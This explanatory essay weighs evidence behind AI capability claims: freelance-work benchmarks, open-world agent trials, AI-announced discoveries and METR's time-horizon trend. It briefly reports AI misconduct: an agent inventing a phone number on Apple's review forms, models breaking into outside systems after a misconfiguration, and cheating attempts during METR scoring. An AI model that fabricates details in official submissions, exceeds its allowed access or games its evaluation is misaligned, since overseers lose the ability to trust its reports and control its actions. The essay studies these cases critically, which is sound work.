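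OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work from about the same time, gave a far more favourable result. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, human raters preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to a professional's in 47% of comparisons. Both figures can be right because they describe different work. GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance clients leave more unsaid, and many of the freelance projects need specialised software. Quoting either figure alone as the share of jobs that AI can do would be misleading.

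Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not fully support the claim that AI can replace workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance project has a brief, a price and an end, whereas an employee also has to decide what needs doing and deal with the consequences months later.

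### Long open-ended trials

Kapoor and colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, propose "open-world evaluations" for work that is too long or messy for a benchmark. An agent gets one large task, usually in a real setting, and researchers study the record of what it did instead of calculating a score. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Earlier examples include an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop with real customers and money.

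For their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides the programming, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

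The researchers found behavior in the record that a pass mark would have hidden. For instance, the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. An employer would want to know that before trusting it with official forms. The agent had also worked out, without prompting, how to make its checks cheaper.

A trial like this can refute the claim that no agent can publish an app, but it provides little evidence about how often one would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate could still succeed on its first attempt, and researchers may be more inclined to write about a success than a failure. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations can't rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They recommend recording every intervention, publishing the logs and costs, and reporting the success rate over repeated attempts where the budget allows.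 At $1,000 a run, 20 attempts at the app would cost $20,000. Anthropic spent about that much on a single experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

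## Judging what a single discovery or demonstration shows

Many claims about AI rest on one striking result, such as a solved problem or a new enzyme, instead of a test score. As with the App Store trial, one success shows that a system can do something but not how often, and it is weaker evidence still of a broad ability such as "doing science". Specialists who examine these results ask roughly six questions:

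1. Was the result already known?
2. What did people contribute?
3. How many attempts failed?
4. Who chose this result, and from what?
5. Who checked it, and how?
6. Does the method work on the next problem?

### Ten problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website. According to an August 2026 report in Quanta Magazine, Bloom suspected that modern techniques could solve many of the more obscure problems but that a core of difficult ones would remain.

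In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further. He posted that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. The Decoder explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

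The first question was enough to refute this claim, and the person best placed to answer it did so almost at once. The narrower claim that GPT-5 could find solutions in the mathematical literature that the site's own maintainer had missed still holds. Some critics overlooked this. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bloom described GPT-5's findings as references, and it was Weil who mistakenly took "listed as open" to mean "unsolved".

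Even a new solution to an Erdős problem needs careful interpretation. A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is very hard or because hardly anyone has tried it, so its age alone is a poor measure of difficulty. It helps to know who had worked on the problem and how far they got.

### The missing denominator

Suppose two companies each announce that their model has solved ten open problems. Company A's model attempted 20 problems and company B's attempted 2,000. If the problems were about equally hard and unrelated to one another, the two announcements mean very different things:

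| | Company A: 10 of 20 | Company B: 10 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 0.5% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 30% to 70% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Chance of solving at least one of the next 20 problems | over 99.9% | about 10% |
| Wrong answers accepted, if all the answers were wrong and the checker let 1 in 200 through | 0.1 | 10 |

The last row shows why the number of failures also affects whether to believe the successes. With a checker that is wrong only once in 200 checks, company B could announce ten solutions without having solved anything.

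A company can report its model's success rate per problem or per run. If it ran the model 100 times on each of 20 problems and solved half of them, perhaps only one run in 200 succeeded. The rate per problem is useful to a buyer who can afford many runs, while a buyer who can afford only one needs the rate per run.

A low success rate matters less when checking answers is quick. If a program can check each answer in seconds, company B can throw away 1,990 failures and keep ten valuable results. Finding the same ten would take about 38 years of work if a chemist had to spend a week checking each answer.

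Some developers do report their failures. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from 90% on one target to 0% on another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets, that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and that Anthropic put the field's usual success rate at 10% to 15%.

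These figures support a claim about protein design far better than one excellent binder would. They also show that the average poorly predicts the result for any particular target. Anthropic chose many targets that researchers often use to compare methods, so that it could compare its results with published ones, but Claude may have learned a good deal about those targets in training. Claude's results on the two novel targets are better evidence of how it would do on a new one.

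Epoch AI has turned Bloom's collection of mathematics problems into a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. When Epoch announced it, the collection listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. If a model tried all 652 and solved ten, that would be a remarkable result, but its success rate would be 1.5%, which clearly wouldn't show a general ability to solve open problems.

### Materials that may not have been new

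Reporting the failures doesn't help if the reported successes are mistaken. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning programs interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

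The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues examined each reported product and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. One problem was unreliable automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns. Another was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the product is then frequently a compound chemists already know.

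Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do. The two sides were partly discussing different claims. The A-Lab ran for 17 days and made many powders with little human help, an achievement in automation. But the title described the materials as novel, and that claim depends on how many of the 41 were new. The dispute was possible only because the team had published its data for every product.

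### The enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

The system, which Anthropic named ART (for "array-associated reverse transcriptases"), occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Researchers asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Its agents worked for 21.5 hours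 in 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye".

The 949 sessions were parts of one search, so they shouldn't be counted as 948 failures and one success. The other 18 reports are a more useful comparison. The method is much more promising if most of them also described something worth studying than if only ART did. Running the same search several times would show whether the agents usually find the pattern or happened to find it once.

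Besides writing the prompt, people picked the enzyme family and the database and chose which finding to pursue. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the announcement with the technical report. In the announcement, Anthropic described its scientists' involvement as only "the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". There is therefore good evidence that Claude was working alone when it noticed the repeats, but not that it did everything that made the finding publishable without help.

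ART was apparently new to the literature but familiar to some specialists. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but it knew of no published work on the whole system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied these enzymes for four years, had nicknamed them "jumbotrons", and had known about the repeats for over a year. The team had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also said that many in the field knew of such systems.

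This would not count against Claude's ability if it found the pattern independently. Noticing what a specialist team had noticed is good evidence of skill, though the team deserves credit for noticing it first. But Mestre's team had used Claude in its work and shared unpublished information with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his statement that the new finding matched the team's work. According to Bot Mutiny, he is concerned that Anthropic used the team's unpublished information to train later models, in which case the discovery could have come partly from the training data. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

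The best evidence against this possibility comes from Anthropic's own technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used the session transcripts to show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that Claude noticed the pattern for itself, but all six authors work for Anthropic, and a model can be quicker to notice something it has read about. A stronger test would be to give the agents a different enzyme family and have outside biologists mark all their reports without knowing which ones Anthropic preferred.

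Biologists also disputed whether this was a discovery at all. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Anthropic doesn't know what ART does. Its scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which in one virus made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active. ART also lacks the *cas* genes found beside CRISPR repeats, so it resembles CRISPR mainly in layout. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the technical report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

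The biologists' objection is strong against the inference that Claude has found the next CRISPR. It is weaker against Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that language models can detect anomalies on their own and so initiate discoveries. That conclusion is about the first step of a discovery, and one clear case is enough to support the claim that a model can take it. News reports went further. The summary of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), in Smithsonian Magazine, called the work "a major advancement" because AI had done it mostly on its own, although its usefulness to biology was unclear.

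### A challenge set in advance

A company that picks its own demonstration can pick one that worked, but an outsider can prevent this by naming the task beforehand. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field, and Claude solved it a month later. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes the result.

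The task was to compute a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to work out how likely particles are to interact in a given way. They calculate it in successive corrections called loops, which get rapidly harder, and von Hippel asked for nine loops in a simplified theory. He chose a problem he knew from attempting similar work to be hard. He also wanted the difficulty to lie in the computation, because mathematical progress, he wrote, depends on new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it.

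Von Hippel's test is less affected by selection than most company announcements, because he committed himself before anyone knew the outcome. Some selection remains, since Anthropic would have been less likely to publish a guest post about a failure. The result is also good evidence only about long calculations that physicists already know how to do in principle, because von Hippel deliberately left the search for new ideas out of his test.

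### What the AI proofs of 2026 imply about other mathematics

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The next day, the proof was in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so this was not another case of finding an old solution, and because a computer checked the proof, a lenient examiner could not have let a gap through. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

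The claim that AI can't prove an important open conjecture is therefore false. By early September, AI had also solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, and von Hippel thought that month had probably changed many people's minds. It is still unclear how far the ability extends across mathematics.

Counting the famous conjectures a proof settles can exaggerate the breadth of the ability behind it. The local smoothing conjecture implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025. These implications make the proof much more valuable to mathematics, but as evidence of a general ability it is closer to one success than to three, because the other two results followed from it.

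The successes may also cluster in certain fields. Bloom told Physics World that AI seemed to do much better at some types of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knew it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", the abstract study of how mathematical structures relate to one another. This is a good reason not to extend a result in analysis to all of mathematics. It isn't evidence that AI can't do category theory unless people have made serious attempts and failed, and sceptics who draw that conclusion also lack a count of the attempts.

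A different kind of success involves elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Their "rank" measures how rich a supply of solutions they have in whole numbers and fractions. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine report from November 2026, describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months, using a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit, and finding more curves can't prove that they don't, since every new record is a finite number. The records are therefore evidence that AI can help push a known method much further, but little evidence about whether it can find the theory that would settle the question.

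People might conclude that AI just speeds up human methods if they had seen only the elliptic curves, or expect it to solve everything else soon if they had seen only the local smoothing proof. Mathematicians could test how far the ability extends by listing open problems from many fields, having specialists rate their difficulty, and publishing every model's result on every problem. Even that test would cover only questions that someone has already stated precisely, and much mathematical work is deciding which questions to ask.

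### Gebru and Bender on the summer's claims

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (September 2026), Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender challenge Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. They also discuss incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems, and mathematical breakthroughs announced by Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Gebru and Bender, experts who examined these cases found that the break-ins were mainly security failures and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked. They also criticize journalists for repeating the companies' descriptions of software in human terms.

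The first question above, whether the mathematics was novel, was decisive for GPT-5's Erdős problems. But experts have to check novelty one result at a time. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which appeared about a month after the article, was new, so any doubts about the summer's results don't apply to AI mathematics in general.

On security, they point to the part people played. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), partly supports them. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. That human error undermines any claim that a model escaped through its own ingenuity, but it doesn't explain how the models got into outside systems once they were connected. Getting into an unprotected system doesn't demonstrate hacking skill, so the evidence to look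 for is how well defended each system was and what the model did to get in.

Gebru and Bender also argue that words like "superintelligence" and "rogue model" make products sound superhuman while shifting responsibility away from the companies that build them. This argument about accountability can be right whatever the models are able to do, because a company is as responsible for a very capable system as for a poor one. Gebru and Bender ask whether the summer brought civilisation-changing breakthroughs or just marketing, but a company can also market a genuine result.

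The question about selection applies to critics too. Gebru and Bender discuss a few heavily advertised episodes, which are probably more likely than quieter results to involve exaggeration. Even if all of them were overblown, that wouldn't show what share of AI results are overblown. To estimate that share, specialists in each field could ask the same six questions about every discovery the main laboratories announced in a given period.

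## Checking a trend line before extending it

People who accept that current models can't do an engineer's job often expect next year's models to manage it, because they extend the trend line of fast-rising benchmark scores. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because scores can't rise above 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's chart of time horizons against models' release dates is probably the best-known evidence about how fast AI is improving.

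### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

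METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and timed their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

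AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 0.5. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

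A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

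### From 50% success to 80%

An employer may care more about which tasks a model completes 80% of the time. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 in the formula gives

β(log₂h − log₂t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39,

so the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The first is about 14 times the second, or 3.8 doublings, which makes β about 0.37. That value gives the model a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task, which is probably lower than someone who had heard only the 14.5-hour figure would expect.

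The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons used to be smaller. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap would be smaller still if only length made tasks hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the case where an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about 0.32 × h, or 4.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figure is only about one hour, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. If a model always fails some short tasks and always solves some long ones, its success rate falls slowly with length, which widens the gap between the two horizons.

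METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. The formula gives about 9 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, but that estimate is too unreliable to use.

Even the 50% figure is very uncertain. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the test set had almost no tasks left that the model couldn't do. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

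### Three versions of the trend

METR has published three main versions of its measurements, with different tasks:

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, of which 14 take eight hours or more | about 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more | about 6.5 months since 2019, 4.3 since 2023, 2.9 since 2024 |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks | about 3.6 months |

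The first version covered models from GPT-2, with a two-second horizon, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues later added o3, which reached 110 minutes, and already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024.

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, the second version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two people to do each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

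Changing the tasks also changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Newer models moved up and older ones moved down, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

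By May 2026 even the larger set was too easy. METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The third version came on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A program can check the answers to these tasks. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, which matters more for forecasts of automated research.

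A rough calculation supports the faster rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different tasks, so the calculation is too rough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4.2, but it suggests that seven months is much too long for this period.

### How much the rate matters

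If the horizon keeps doubling every D months, the time it takes to reach a target is

D × log₂(target / current horizon).

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.63 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2:

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months | 43 months |

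Counting from November 2026, models would reach the working month around September 2027 at the fast rate and around June 2028 at the slow one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to the same target and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the slow rate now gives about the earliest date in that range.

An error in the rate matters more the further ahead someone looks. The two rates give dates about 9 months apart for the working month and 21 months apart for the working year. An error in the current horizon shifts every date equally. If the true figure were 13.5 hours instead of 27, each date would be one doubling time later.

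The required success rate can matter as much as the growth rate. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and grows equally fast. Models would then reach 80% success on month-long tasks about 8 months after they reached 50% at the fast growth rate, or 16 months after at the slow one. If the gap were 14-fold, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, the delays would be 14 and 27 months. The claim that AI will do month-long tasks by late 2027 therefore can't be judged unless it includes a success rate.

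### Unrealistic tasks and doubtful human times

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin challenges the measurement itself. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and criticises how METR timed people. He also notes that people widely share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers.

METR's own evidence supports much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of real changes to METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, someone who knew the project well would finish a 27-hour task in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. METR tells readers to treat its times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

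METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when people judged their results as a whole than when the results were marked automatically. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

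The best defence of the chart is that these faults affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the doubling time doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues point out that even if their figures were off by a factor of ten, the extended trend would still have agents completing many software tasks that take people days or weeks, and would get there in under a decade. At a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold overestimate delays each date by about 23 months. They also found similar growth on the less messy and the messier tasks. But even the messier tasks were marked automatically, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out slower growth on the tasks that make up an engineer's job.

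A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this defence as far as the human times are concerned. METR had used only the times of people who succeeded, although nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. The reanalysis accounted for these failures and for the uncertainty in each task's length. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

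ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one kind of error that would change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. For example, if the recorded horizon rose from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, it doubled five times, or once every 3.6 months. But if an ordinary professional would have needed 64 hours for the tasks recorded at 32, the horizon really doubled six times, or once every 3 months. Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would instead make the doubling time look too short, and in the January 2026 version METR had estimated most of those times without timing anyone.

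Ramez Naam bases a different objection on how AI performs inside the companies that build it. In November, he compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work of this kind would lag the chart by about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

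A growing gap would mean that the rate is wrong for real work, which is a more serious objection than a large but constant gap. But the evidence that the gap is growing covers only a few months. The long horizons are also Naam's estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements. He also says staff may have given the models some impossible tasks, which would make the internal horizons look shorter.

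### A scale without equal units

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can show how fast AI is improving. That would require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Lewis accepts that benchmarks mostly put models in the right order, but a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

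Suppose three successive models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The second improvement is four times the first in hours (12 against 3) but equal to it in doublings (two each). Neither calculation shows which improvement was harder to achieve or made more difference to what the models could do.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this problem in METR's data. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. When they allowed for this flat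 stretch, they predicted results they had set aside for testing more accurately than METR's method did.

This affects any trend fitted to models since 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the growth after it came in the range below 30 minutes, where gains were easier. Current horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising steadily between 27 and 167 hours.

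Lewis's argument is strong against the claim that AI is becoming ten times as capable every year, because no one can say what "ten times as capable" means. It is weaker against the claim that models will complete half of month-long tasks like METR's by September 2027. Evaluators could test that claim by timing how long people take on the tasks and counting how many the models complete, without a general scale of capability.

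Task length may also stop being a consistent measure when tasks are very long. Cotra notes that people can split a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, yet Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them, and extending the trend would underestimate their progress. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

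### Curves that flatten later

Growth that will eventually slow down can look exponential for a long time. Imagine two horizons that both start at one hour. The first doubles in every period forever. The second grows almost as fast at the beginning but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000 hours, following the formula

1,000 × 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999),

where n is the number of periods.

| Periods | Steady doubling | Growth towards a ceiling |
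|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours |
| 8 | 256 hours | 204 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours |

After five periods the curves differ by 3%. METR couldn't detect a difference that small with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By the time the curves were clearly apart, a forecast based on the wrong one would already have failed.

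METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when a flattening curve is fitted to early data, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Both points are right, and they are good reasons not to publish a predicted ceiling. But they don't show that growth will continue, because the data fit a curve that flattens as well as one that keeps rising. A critic who says the trend must flatten eventually is probably right too, but that doesn't help predict 2027 unless the critic can say what will slow growth and roughly when.

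Growth could also speed up. In their 2025 paper, METR's researchers tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date. An exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than either. The doubling time has since shortened, so extending the seven-month trend would have underestimated progress.

### When to extend a trend

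A trend should be extended only if the measurement stays the same. If evaluators replace the tasks, they should test some of the old models on the new tasks, as METR did for 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, so that they can tell how much of the change came from the models. The marking rules have to stay the same too. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating attempts. The results should also hold on other tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for its easier tasks.

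A trend line also needs enough points. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Those two points give a doubling time of two months, and extending that line to November 2026 gives more than 300 hours, compared with the 27 hours that METR found on its new tasks. The intervals for the two models had overlapped from the start. Longer series give steadier estimates, but the choice of starting date still matters. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the early evidence that growth had sped up rested on six data points.

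A trend is safer to extend when people know what causes it and whether the cause will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part, so the post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, does not show that slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward the model automatically. If this explanation is right, the fast rate is a reasonable guide to progress on other tasks that a computer can check, but a poor guide to progress on work that only people can judge.

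The forecast should have a range as well as a central date. For month-long tasks at 50% success, the two doubling times alone give a range from September 2027 to June 2028, and uncertainty about the current horizon widens it. A forecast of when AI will replace engineers also has to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and an engineer's job, which could be larger than all the other uncertainties.

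Forecasters should record their predictions before the results come in. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached only a little over two hours. He revised his expectations in public, and readers could see which argument had led to a poor prediction.

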